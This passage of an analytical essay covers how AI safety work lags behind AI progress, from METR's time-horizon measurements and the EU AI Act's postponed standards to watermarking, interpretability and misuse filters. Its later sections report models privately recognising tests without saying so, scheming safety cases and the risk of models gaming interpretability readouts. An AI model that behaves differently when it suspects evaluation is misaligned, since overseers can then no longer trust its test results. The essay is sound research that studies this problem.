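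Starting the calculation after that stretch is a partial check, but the result depends heavily on which model it ends with. The horizon rose from 121 minutes for OpenAI's o3 to 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, released 222 days later, which implies a doubling time of about 158 days. Ending instead with Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour estimate has a very wide confidence interval, implies about 115 days.

Designers also can't keep adding longer tasks indefinitely, because longer tasks take longer to build. Timing a person on a 250-hour task takes six weeks. Timing a 2,000-hour task would take a year, and at the central rate the best models would progress from 250-hour to 2,000-hour tasks in about 13 months. The existing set of human completion times took several researcher-years to collect and is still incomplete. For most of its long tasks, METR estimated the times instead, which is quicker but makes the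 results less certain.

Building the suite faster helps a good deal. If designers could finish in six months, the horizon would grow by a factor of only 2.6, and it would be 14 hours on the suite's first day instead of 37.

### MirrorCode and the November update

METR ran into this problem when it tried to get much longer tasks. It funded and helped develop MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks, with the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, a model must rebuild an entire program without seeing the source code, and its version must produce exactly the same output, including on tests the model never sees. There are 25 programs, and the hardest would probably take an engineer months.

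*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) presented preliminary results on 10 April as evidence that AI could already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the benchmark's full launch on 26 June, 77 days later. A METR staff member wrote in an online discussion that models seemed to have partly saturated MirrorCode while it was still in development, and that its tasks were less representative of METR's existing suite than intended. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a set of bioinformatics tools with about 16,000 lines of code in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI thinks the same job would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. The original programs are public, so some of the code may have been in the models' training data, although the models also rebuilt several programs that they showed no sign of having memorised.

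MirrorCode could still measure further progress. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56 per cent and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Epoch AI describes a public leaderboard that uses only the 15 medium and large programs. But a single attempt can take longer than the time available for testing. One cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days, longer than the two weeks METR had with Mythos 5.1 before its release. Even with the leaderboard's limit of seven days per attempt, an evaluator who finds a mistake in the set-up may not have time to start again.

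METR's latest results appeared on 20 November. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, explains that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential on tasks whose results a computer can check, but models did worse on tasks that require judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments.

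In one of the new tasks, METR asked models to design AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Greg Burnham and Tom Adamczewski, who build benchmarks at Epoch AI, argue in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that saturation is less alarming than it seems and that AI can speed up benchmark building. Language models helped write test cases for MirrorCode, for example. But if people still have to come up with the tasks, AI will shorten build time by less than its programming ability suggests.

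### Old models in new studies

Several research teams measured in 2026 how far academic studies lag behind the models. The broadest count of delays, *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026), covers 1,845 publications since 2023 that compared language models with one another, with people or with a benchmark. The median publication appeared 474 days, or almost 16 months, after the release of the newest model it tested. The median delay rose from 246 days in 2023 to 557 in 2025, then fell slightly to 531 in 2026. However, developers were replacing models so often that publications got no closer to the newest available models in 2026. The share of publications that appeared after the developer had released a successor to the newest model tested rose from 69 per cent in 2023 to 97 per cent in 2026.

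For 545 journal articles, Gabashvili also had the date the journal received the manuscript. By then the model studied was a median of 299 days old, and publication took a median of 137 more days. Of the 494 articles published after a successor to their model was released, 398 reached the journal after that release, so immediate publication would have kept only 96 from being overtaken.

These figures don't measure how long the research took. The 299 days may include months before a team began using the model and time in peer review at other journals that rejected the paper. The median model age at submission or posting was 275 days for complex evaluations and 266 for basic ones, so slow, careful methods were not clearly to blame for the delay. However, Gabashvili often had to classify studies from limited descriptions. The sample is not random, and three-quarters of it concerns health.

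Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far behind the tested models were in ability rather than age. They identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming, and compared the best model in each paper with the best one available when the researchers ran their tests. They used Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks and puts GPT-5 at 150 points. The median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. This gap does not include the delay between testing and publication.

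The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers do not give the date of their tests. For those papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed a date 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave the date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Assuming that every undated test took place a year before publication produced a similar figure, 3.83, while assuming no delay produced 14.84. Most tests may be about a year old when they are published, or researchers who record the date may also choose better models. Either way, the median paper was behind, and the gap grew by about 4 points a year.

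The medical literature shows the same trend. In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records published between January 2023 and June 2026, and could calculate a lag for the 5,775 that named a model in the title or abstract. The mean lag rose from 1.33 quarters (about four months) to 6.08 (about eighteen months). Some increase was inevitable because chatbots were still new in early 2023. If researchers had kept using the same mix of model families as in 2023, the lag would have reached almost 11 quarters.

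Randomised trials, the most reliable studies in the collection, tested models about 4.6 quarters older than those in ordinary studies. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the researchers' choice of model caused this delay, not the length of the trials. They found that 62 per cent of the trials used a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16 per cent of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, trials were no further behind than other designs.

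That conclusion is weaker than it looks. The second group had only 22 trials, and 11 of them named GPT-4. The lag for families still in development also seems to be counted from a recent version. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, yet the median lag for studies naming it was one quarter. A slow trial that used the original GPT-4 could therefore look up to date, and half of the trials did not specify a version. Long trials are also more likely to outlast their models, so some teams may have chosen a current model that its developer abandoned before the trial ended. The choice of model clearly matters, but these data can't rule out that trial length matters too.

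Faster journals would fix only part of the delay. Preprints and regularly updated results would make findings available sooner, but they can't help if the tests used an old model. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, found three preprints posted on the same day in July 2026 whose newest models were about 455 to 722 days old. Researchers could do more by using a current model when they start and recording the date of their tests. Only 18 per cent of the full papers Gringras and Salahshoor examined recorded that date. Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that a newer model can replace the old one.

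### Claims that expire and claims that last

If researchers correctly recorded that GPT-4o got 68 per cent on a test in September 2024, that finding stays true after newer models are released. Gringras and Salahshoor accept that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth", and they did not rerun any of the studies to see whether newer models would change the results. An older model may also be the right one to study if hospitals or schools are still using it.

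The problem starts when someone presents the result as a claim about language models in general, which Gringras and Salahshoor estimate 52.5 per cent of abstracts do. Iacono therefore distinguishes a model's age from a claim's currency, which is how well the evidence still supports the claim after models and products have changed. In the 40 studies he audited from the year to July 2026, the newest model was a median of 281 days old. Thirty-five studies tested at least one model family that already had a successor, but only three clearly repeated any tests on a newer model. He selected the studies for variety and coded them alone, so the numbers describe his collection, not the whole field. The table summarises his proposal for sorting claims, which is more useful than these counts.

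| Kind of claim | Examples | How quickly it may expire |
|---|---|---|
| Ability or ranking | Test scores, or a statement that AI cannot do a task | Often with the next major model |
| Behaviour of a product | Refusals, use of tools, speed, cost | When the company changes the model or the product |
| Patterns of error | Types of mistake, effects of wording | Varies; a pattern may outlast the score |
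| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, working habits | Usually more slowly |

Nobody has tested how well these categories predict which findings will endure, and METR's developer trial is a difficult case for the last category. The trial concerned people's work, but its early finding that AI slowed developers down did not hold for long. By February 2026, METR's newer data suggested that AI was speeding them up. The effect depended on how good the models were, which Iacono warns can happen.

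The first category includes both findings that a model can do something dangerous and findings that it cannot. Evidence of a dangerous ability usually remains relevant because the model's successors will probably have it too. Findings that a model lacks such an ability are much more likely to become outdated, yet companies often rely on them when they argue that a model is safe to release. Google DeepMind's scheming safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro dealt with this by covering only immediate successors within four months. If the best models' horizon doubles every 131 days, it nearly doubles in that time, though a horizon measured on software tasks may be a poor guide to how quickly the ability to scheme improves.

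## Technical standards that were not ready when the law was due to apply

In most of the cases so far, a decision went ahead on schedule and the safety work arrived afterwards. In 2026, however, European Union legislators postponed part of the EU's AI Act because the technical standards that companies needed to comply with it were unfinished. The delay was 16 months for some AI systems and a year for others.

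The postponed rules cover "high-risk" systems, most of which are everyday applications rather than frontier models. Armangau's *European Commission proposes delaying full implementation of AI Act to 2027* gives examples such as software that analyses CVs, evaluates exams or assesses loan applications. The rules also cover AI in products that have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys.

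### What the law leaves to the standards

Since 1985, EU product laws have generally set essential requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. The AI Act works the same way. It requires the makers of high-risk systems to manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs, inform users, allow for human oversight, and achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Two independent standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing the standards that explain how to meet these requirements. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the European Commission lists ten subjects for the standards and asks for practical test methods and objective criteria.

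The law requires software that ranks job applicants to be suitably accurate, but it doesn't specify how many errors are acceptable or how to count them. If a company that sells such software follows a harmonised standard on accuracy, which is voluntary, the authorities presume that it has met the requirement. Without a standard, the company has to devise its own tests and persuade the authorities that they are good enough. Adam Leon Smith, who writes a newsletter on AI standards, describes this as a more complex and costly way to comply.

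Smith reports that some cybersecurity requirements in an earlier law, the Radio Equipment Directive, had no harmonised standards until 2025, so nearly all manufacturers had to plan on paying an approved outside assessor instead of checking their own products. Under the AI Act, a company whose system needed outside assessment might have found neither a standard nor an approved assessor. Armangau quotes Hanane Taidi, whose organisation represents independent assessors, as saying that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating national authorities, and that assessors could not get official status until those authorities were in place.

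### How the dates slipped

The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated on 21 October 2026, gives most of the dates below. The vote and the new application dates also appear in the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The date of the provisional agreement comes from Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026).

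| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards by April 2025 |
| 12 July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act; rules for stand-alone high-risk systems are to apply from 2 August 2026 |
| 23 June 2025 | The Commission sets a new deadline of 31 August 2025 |
| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures, aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes postponing the high-risk rules |
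| 2 February 2026 | The Commission misses its deadline for guidance on high-risk systems |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and the Council, which represents member states, reach a provisional agreement |
| 16 June 2026 | Parliament approves it by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions |
| 27 July 2026 | The postponement takes effect |
| 14 October 2026 | The first harmonised standard gains legal effect |
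| 2 December 2027 | New date for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | New date for AI inside regulated products (previously 2 August 2027) |

The second deadline can hardly have been a serious plan. After CEN and CENELEC missed the first one, the Commission gave them 69 days to deliver everything. It also gave them two months to submit an updated work programme, so the programme could have arrived only about a week before the work was due. The committee's slides, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), put the new deadline a year later, in August 2026, and projected the first standards for the second half of that year.

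CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the emergency measures. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the final vote. In that case, any comments from the consultation would wait for the next edition. Even so, more than nine months before the rules for stand-alone systems were due to apply, the organisations were planning to finish after that date, in the fourth quarter of 2026.

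The Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for explaining which systems count as high-risk, which a company needs to know before any standard is of much use to it. Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance* reports that officials wanted more time to take account of comments, and that this was the second missed deadline. They had released a draft by mid-June, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). The guidance did not depend on agreement in a standards committee, so slow committees can't explain all of the delay.

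Postponing the rules took time too. The Commission's proposal, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became law 250 days after publication (date from White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), six days before the rules would have applied to stand-alone systems. Until the agreement in May gave companies a fair idea of the outcome, they had to either spend money preparing for the August date, sooner than turned out to be necessary, or risk being unprepared if legislators didn't postpone it in time.

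Moving the date also changed which work counts as late. A company needs a standard before it has to comply, preferably some months before, while it can still change its product. The first standard gained legal effect 73 days after the old date for stand-alone systems but almost 14 months before the new one. It went from late to early because legislators moved the date, not because anyone worked faster. Companies no longer had to comply without standards, but the people the rules were meant to protect had to wait longer for that protection.

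### One finished standard

The finished standard, EN 18286, covers quality management, meaning the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems in line with the Act. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), and announced its publication on 30 July in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Following it did not yet give companies the legal presumption. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission first checks a finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission listed EN 18286 on 14 October, 94 days after adoption. If the old date had stood, CEN and CENELEC would have finished the standard three weeks before the law applied, but companies would not have had the presumption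 until more than ten weeks after.

On 21 October, the European Parliamentary Research Service said the other standards were still in development, and no second harmonised standard appears to have followed by early December. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) reports the status of the drafts in July.

| Draft | Subject | Stage on 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18281 | Computer vision | Consultation over; comments under review before another vote |
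| prEN 18288 | Taxonomy | In consultation until 16 July |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | In consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In consultation until 30 July |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | In consultation until 20 August |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality and governance | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |

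EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long the remaining standards will take. Its consultation ended on 22 January 2026, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, and it was listed 265 days later. At that pace, the risk-management standard would be ready in late April 2027, about seven months before the rules apply to stand-alone systems. If consultation on the bias and data standards began in mid-September and lasted the same 12 weeks, they would be ready around the end of August 2027, leaving about three months. The Commission's proposal would have given companies six months to prepare once standards or other tools were available. Skipping the final vote could save some time, although EN 18286 went through one.

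### Why the work took so long

The Commission estimates that European standards take six years on average, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). In October 2026 it proposed changes that it thinks would cut this to four years. It had allowed less than two years for the AI standards. EN 18286 took almost 41 months from the first request to its listing, which was late but still much faster than average. A standard that took six years from the same request would not be ready until May 2029, after both of the new dates.

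The Commission also set its deadline before anyone could know exactly what the standards had to cover. It first requested them almost 14 months before the final Act was published, and later revised the request to match the final text. Starting early was sensible, because waiting for that text would have left only about two years before the rules applied, but it was a mistake to rely on a delivery date for work that nobody had properly scoped.

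Smith points out that the Act calls for standards in areas with no existing state of the art, and the Commission described the subjects as technically complex and novel. Even quality management, the first subject the committee finished, needed new material. BSI (2026), Britain's standards body, compared the Act's requirements with two international standards, ISO 9001 and ISO/IEC 42001. Neither covered the reporting of serious incidents or communication with the authorities, and ISO/IEC 42001 lets an organisation select its controls.

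Cybersecurity may be easier to write standards for, since specialists have been doing so for decades. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for products such as routers and connected locks. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the standard came out on 18 November 2026, about 21 months after the request. EN 18286 took almost 38 months to be adopted. The comparison is loose because the cybersecurity standard sets out general principles and more than 30 others are still in preparation.

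The AI committee was also unusually large. Its slides mention organisations from more than 20 countries, including businesses, researchers, consumer groups and charities, and many experts who had never drafted a standard. All of them had to reach consensus. Extra experts can write several drafts at once, but they can't shorten the 12-week consultation, and each one is another person to persuade. In February 2025 the Commission reviewed every draft, hoping to save time later by catching problems that would otherwise lead it to reject a finished standard.

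A smaller committee would probably have been quicker, but it would also have made it easier for a few companies to write the rules for everyone else, which critics say is already happening.

### The code of practice

The rules for general-purpose models, which include frontier models, depended on a separate code of practice that the Act called for by 2 May 2025. Independent experts completed it on 10 July, 69 days late. The developers' obligations began on 2 August, so they had just over three weeks to read the finished code. The same code recommends 20 business days for most outside evaluations.

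The code was finished a little over two months after its deadline, but still before companies needed it. It was ready in time because the delay was short, even though it had less margin than the high-risk standards. The original schedules left only three months between the code's deadline and the obligations, compared with about 15 months for the standards, but the first standard was more than 17 months late.

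Developers could also cope more easily with the code's delay. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's timeline, fines for providers of general-purpose models did not apply in August 2025, and enforcement began a year later. Developers therefore had time to correct a misreading of the code. They were also far fewer than the companies making high-risk systems, and several already had written safety policies that the code could build on. A small company with one recruitment product is in a much weaker position when the standards are late.

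The code could be produced quickly partly because it has less legal effect than a harmonised standard. It did not need agreement among national standards bodies or a listing in the Official Journal, but following it does not give a developer the presumption of compliance that such a standard provides. The Commission had not requested harmonised standards for general-purpose models by October 2026. If it does, their drafters can draw on the code and on some experience of how companies use it.

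### The dispute over postponement

The European Parliament and Council postponed the rules in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), arguing in the preamble that late standards and late national authorities had made compliance a heavier burden than expected. The best argument for the delay is that a requirement protects nobody if companies can't tell how to meet it and there is no authority to check. Small companies would have suffered most, because they can't easily pay lawyers to interpret a vague duty. Niestadt (2026) reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that SMEunited, which represents small companies, wanted the rules to wait for both standards and official guidance.

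Critics replied that people would go unprotected in the meantime. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a campaign group, told Armangau that someone could lose a loan to a biased AI model without ever knowing it. The consumer organisation BEUC described the Commission's wider package as deregulation that mainly benefited large technology companies. Laws on discrimination and data protection still give a rejected applicant some protection, but for another 16 months the AI Act will not require the maker of a stand-alone system to manage its risks, check its data or allow for human oversight.

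These claims are hard to weigh because the Commission estimated only what businesses would save from the later dates, which it put at between €68 million and €204 million. It carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical, so there is no comparable estimate of the harm to people who apply for jobs or loans. Across a union of about 450 million people, a modest amount of harm could outweigh those savings, but nobody has shown that it would.

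The late standards were a real reason for postponement, but they may also have been a convenient one. Hogan Lovells mentions considerable geopolitical pressure on the EU to reduce the burden on technology companies, and the Commission had promised in February 2025 to simplify regulation. If CEN and CENELEC had met their first deadline, the case for postponement would have been much weaker, though the national authorities would still have been missing. We can't know whether meeting that deadline would have kept the August 2026 date.

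Legislators could have applied the high-risk rules on time and delayed the fines, as they did with the rules for general-purpose models. Companies would have had to start work on obvious risks without being fined for honest mistakes about the details. This would have addressed the complaint about missing standards better than the complaint about missing authorities, and it would have given less to companies that wanted the rules dropped.

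### Who gains when standards are late

Companies help write the standards, and they gain time if late standards lead legislators to postpone the rules. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. If so, some of the people best able to slow the work may also benefit from the delay.

Whether a company prefers late standards depends on how likely it thinks legislators are to postpone the rules. Suppose it saves S if they postpone the rules and loses U if the rules apply on time without standards. If p is the chance of postponement, the company gains on average from late standards when pS > (1 − p)U, or p > U/(S + U). If S is three times U, the company would prefer late standards if it thought the chance of postponement was above one in four. After 2026, companies have reason to think postponement more likely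 than before.

Under the Commission's original proposal, the rules would have applied six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other tools were available, or 12 months after for AI inside regulated products, and no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. Until those deadlines, each month's delay in the standards could have given companies another month before the rules applied. The final law instead fixed the start dates at those deadlines, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. CCIA Europe, a lobby group for large technology companies, had asked for those dates. They gave companies certainty and the longest delay the proposal allowed, but they also meant that late standards would no longer automatically give companies more time.

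None of this shows that anyone slowed the work on purpose. The new subject matter, large committee and unrealistic deadline are enough to explain the delay, and many participants wanted the standards soon because companies without them face higher costs and more legal risk. Outsiders would struggle to find evidence either way. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked which organisations the committee's experts worked for, the Commission replied that the responsible department had no documents showing this.

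The Ombudsman's inquiry examined transparency and accountability, not the causes of delay. It ended on 25 November 2026 with no finding of maladministration, according to the Ombudsman's page for the reply from the European Commission (2026). Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the Ombudsman still wanted more openness.

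If postponing the new dates took as long as the first postponement, the Commission would have to propose it by 27 March 2027 for it to take effect before 2 December. If the risk-management standard moved at the same pace as EN 18286, it would not be ready until about a month after that March deadline, so the Commission would have to decide whether to ask for more time before it knew whether companies needed it. Anyone hoping for another delay would benefit if the drafts still looked unfinished in March.

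## Safety techniques that were not ready when products were released

A company can hold back a product until a safety technique is ready, just as EU legislators postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems when the standards were not ready. Developers have usually launched without waiting. OpenAI released ChatGPT before teachers or editors had a reliable way to recognise its writing, and developers can still read only part of what goes on inside their models. Anthropic made an exception in November 2026, when it announced that it was holding back new models until its filters against misuse improved.

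### Marking AI-generated content

A hidden mark lets people check later whether AI produced a text, picture or recording. Text is the hardest to mark because a string of ordinary words leaves little room to hide anything. The usual method is statistical and relies on the fact that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, often with several plausible choices. In a scheme that John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland posted in January 2023, software uses the previous token to split the vocabulary at random into a "green" half and a "red" half, then makes the model more likely to choose green tokens. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who knows the rule can recreate the split and count the green tokens.

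An unmarked text of T tokens should have about T/2 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √T/2. For 200 tokens, that is 100 green tokens, give or take 7. The chance of an unmarked text that long having 140 or more is less than one in 100 million. Marks in short texts are much harder to detect. In a 20-token message, the same 70 per cent is only 14 green tokens, which happens by luck about 6 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing also weakens the mark. If it lowers the longer text's count to 120, an unmarked text would score that high about 3 times in 1,000, which is too often for a university that checks thousands of essays.

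Pictures have more room for a hidden pattern. Google's SynthID changes the pixels in ways that people can't see but a detector can. Another approach is to attach a provenance record to the file. The camera or image generator records which tool made the picture, adds a digital fingerprint of the picture, and signs both cryptographically, so anyone can check whether someone has altered the picture or the record. An industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC published its first specification for these records in January 2022. But a screenshot doesn't keep the record, so a picture without one could have come from anywhere. This makes the records more useful for proving where a picture came from than for catching people who want to hide it.

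| Date | Days after ChatGPT | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | 0 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 31 January 2023 | 62 | OpenAI launches a detector of AI-written text |
| 20 July 2023 | 232 | OpenAI withdraws the detector because of its low accuracy |
| 21 July 2023 | 233 | Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, pledge at the White House to develop ways of marking AI-generated audio and images |
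| 29 August 2023 | 272 | Google introduces SynthID for images |
| 14 May 2024 | 531 | Google extends SynthID to text from its Gemini chatbot |
| 23 October 2024 | 693 | Google publishes the text method and releases the code |
| 2 August 2026 | 1,341 | The EU's marking duty begins for newly launched systems |
| 3 November 2026 | 1,434 | US midterm elections |

OpenAI's detector classified text by its style rather than by looking for a watermark. OpenAI reported that it caught 26 per cent of AI-written passages and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human-written ones. At those rates, a teacher checking 100 essays, 10 of them written by AI, could expect it to flag about three of the AI-written essays and eight of the human-written ones.

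On 28 November 2022, two days before ChatGPT came out, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, wrote on his blog that the company had a working prototype of a text watermark. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that OpenAI had had a watermark ready for about a year without releasing it. In a company survey, nearly 30 per cent of ChatGPT users had said they would use it less if OpenAI marked its text and a rival did not. OpenAI replied that people could remove the mark by having another model reword the text, and that marking might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. These objections are fair, but Google knew about the same weaknesses and marked Gemini's text anyway. Text watermarking was late for ChatGPT's launch, perhaps by only a few months, but OpenAI could have used it afterwards and chose not to.

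The EU's AI Act requires companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it. This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission's Omnibus proposal, which also postponed the high-risk rules, would have given systems already on the market until 2 February 2027. Legislators shortened this grace period but kept it, so a system launched in July 2026 could still produce unmarked content into the autumn.

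### Undisclosed videos in the 2026 midterms

An election is a useful test because nobody can postpone it until a technique is ready, and a label that appears after polling day doesn't help the people who voted. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) listed at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI by 4 September 2026. The project's count had passed 220 by mid-October, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Thirteen days before the vote, Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) reported that spending had reached $137 million and that more than 70 per cent of the AI videos carried no disclosure. That comes to at least 150 or so videos. The true number is probably higher, since the project can count only the ads it recognises as AI-made, and undisclosed ones are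 harder to recognise.

These campaigns knew their videos were AI-made and could have told voters so with a line of text on the screen, without a watermark, but they had no obligation to do so. Dale Leal (2026) notes in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that no federal rule covers the use of AI in politics. In *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, Franz and Ridout (2026) blame a patchwork of state laws for the lack of disclosure.

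Hidden marks matter more when a campaign would rather not label a video, because a broadcaster or website could check the file and add the label itself. For this to work, the company that makes the video tool has to mark its output, the broadcaster or website needs a detector that recognises that company's mark, and somebody has to be responsible for checking. The Wesleyan figures concern visible disclosure, so they don't show how many of the videos carried a hidden mark.

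Campaigns willing to be open had the means of disclosure but mostly didn't use them. Marking still wasn't ready to stop a determined deceiver in November 2026 and may never be, because a deceiver can choose a tool that adds no mark.

### The race to see inside models

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Developers can see all the numbers a model computes but mostly don't know what they mean. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He wanted to be able to scan a model for problems, such as a tendency to deceive or seek power, as a doctor scans a patient with an MRI. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tested and deployed its most capable models.

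Models are hard to interpret because a single unit usually responds to many unrelated concepts. Researchers found that a sparse autoencoder could pick out combinations of units that match one concept each. Anthropic used this technique to identify more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case Anthropic had found at most about 3 per cent. In one experiment, a team deliberately gave a model a flaw and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability.

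Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, but Amodei bet that a sophisticated "MRI for AI" was five to ten years away, between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those figures, the MRI would arrive three to nine years after the first such systems. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability. Even a full two years would not close a three-year gap, though he argued that partial progress would also help.

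By September 2026, Amodei thought that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he called for slower progress so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He had not supported earlier calls for a pause because he thought the models of 2023 were too weak to be worth studying for these dangers. He now argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the chance of something going seriously wrong. If he is right about the earlier models, some of the safety work could not have started much sooner, whatever the budget.

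Some researchers doubt that interpretability scans will ever be good enough. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, whose author used to think otherwise, argues that interpretability is not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards on powerful systems. A company can sensibly delay a release for two years if the tool will work by then, but if the tool will never be reliable, the company needs another basis for deciding whether to release.

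### What developers did with interpretability in 2026

Interpretability results have arrived in time to inform release decisions. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, its researchers examined the model with natural language autoencoders, which translate its internal activity into readable English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. This is directly relevant to Apollo Research's difficulty with the same model, because some of the model's awareness of being tested evidently did not appear in what it wrote.

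The method also helped with more ordinary faults. An early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, and the translated activity suggested that it had fixed on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. The researchers followed this up and found training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in other languages.

The translations are not reliable enough to use alone. Dubach points out in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* that they can contain false claims and that the result depends on which layer of the model researchers examine. Researchers therefore need to confirm recurring themes by other methods. Developers would also spoil the tool if they rewarded a model for harmless-looking translations, because the model could learn to satisfy the reader.

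When Anthropic assessed Mythos 5.2 in November, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated tests, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model privately treated the situation as a test and that this affected its behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports the results.

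| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic acknowledged that awareness of testing reduced its confidence, but released the model with the highest figure of the four. Cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test is more dangerous than its test results indicate, whereas one that plays along with an obviously artificial scenario may be less dangerous. Nobody could say whether 43 per cent was too high without knowing which of these happened and how often.

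Anthropic's wider case for safety rests mainly on evidence other than interpretability. The eight main claims in its August risk report cover questions such as what models could do unnoticed and whether harm would be caught in time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi reads the argument as relying primarily on models' written reasoning to detect misbehaviour, with some reassurance from interpretability. Anthropic's report defines misalignment by what a reasonable person would object to with full understanding, for example from "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk in August. In its system card of 1 September, it attributed the increase to the recent disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests, which people had found by searching transcripts.

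By late 2026 Anthropic was using interpretability to investigate models before release, but there is no public record of an interpretability finding stopping a release. The findings may still have had influence, since a company can fix the problems they reveal without mentioning it. The 2027 goal is not yet due, but the reliable scan that Amodei described was not ready in time for the 2026 releases.

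### Filters that held up a release

Misuse filters are meant to stop people from using a capable model to plan a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. They use classifiers, models that sort text into categories, to check requests and replies and block the risky ones. Because of these filters, Anthropic offers its most capable model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable's strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer it to everyone. Mythos is the same underlying model, offered to organisations that apply for access to do beneficial work in those fields.

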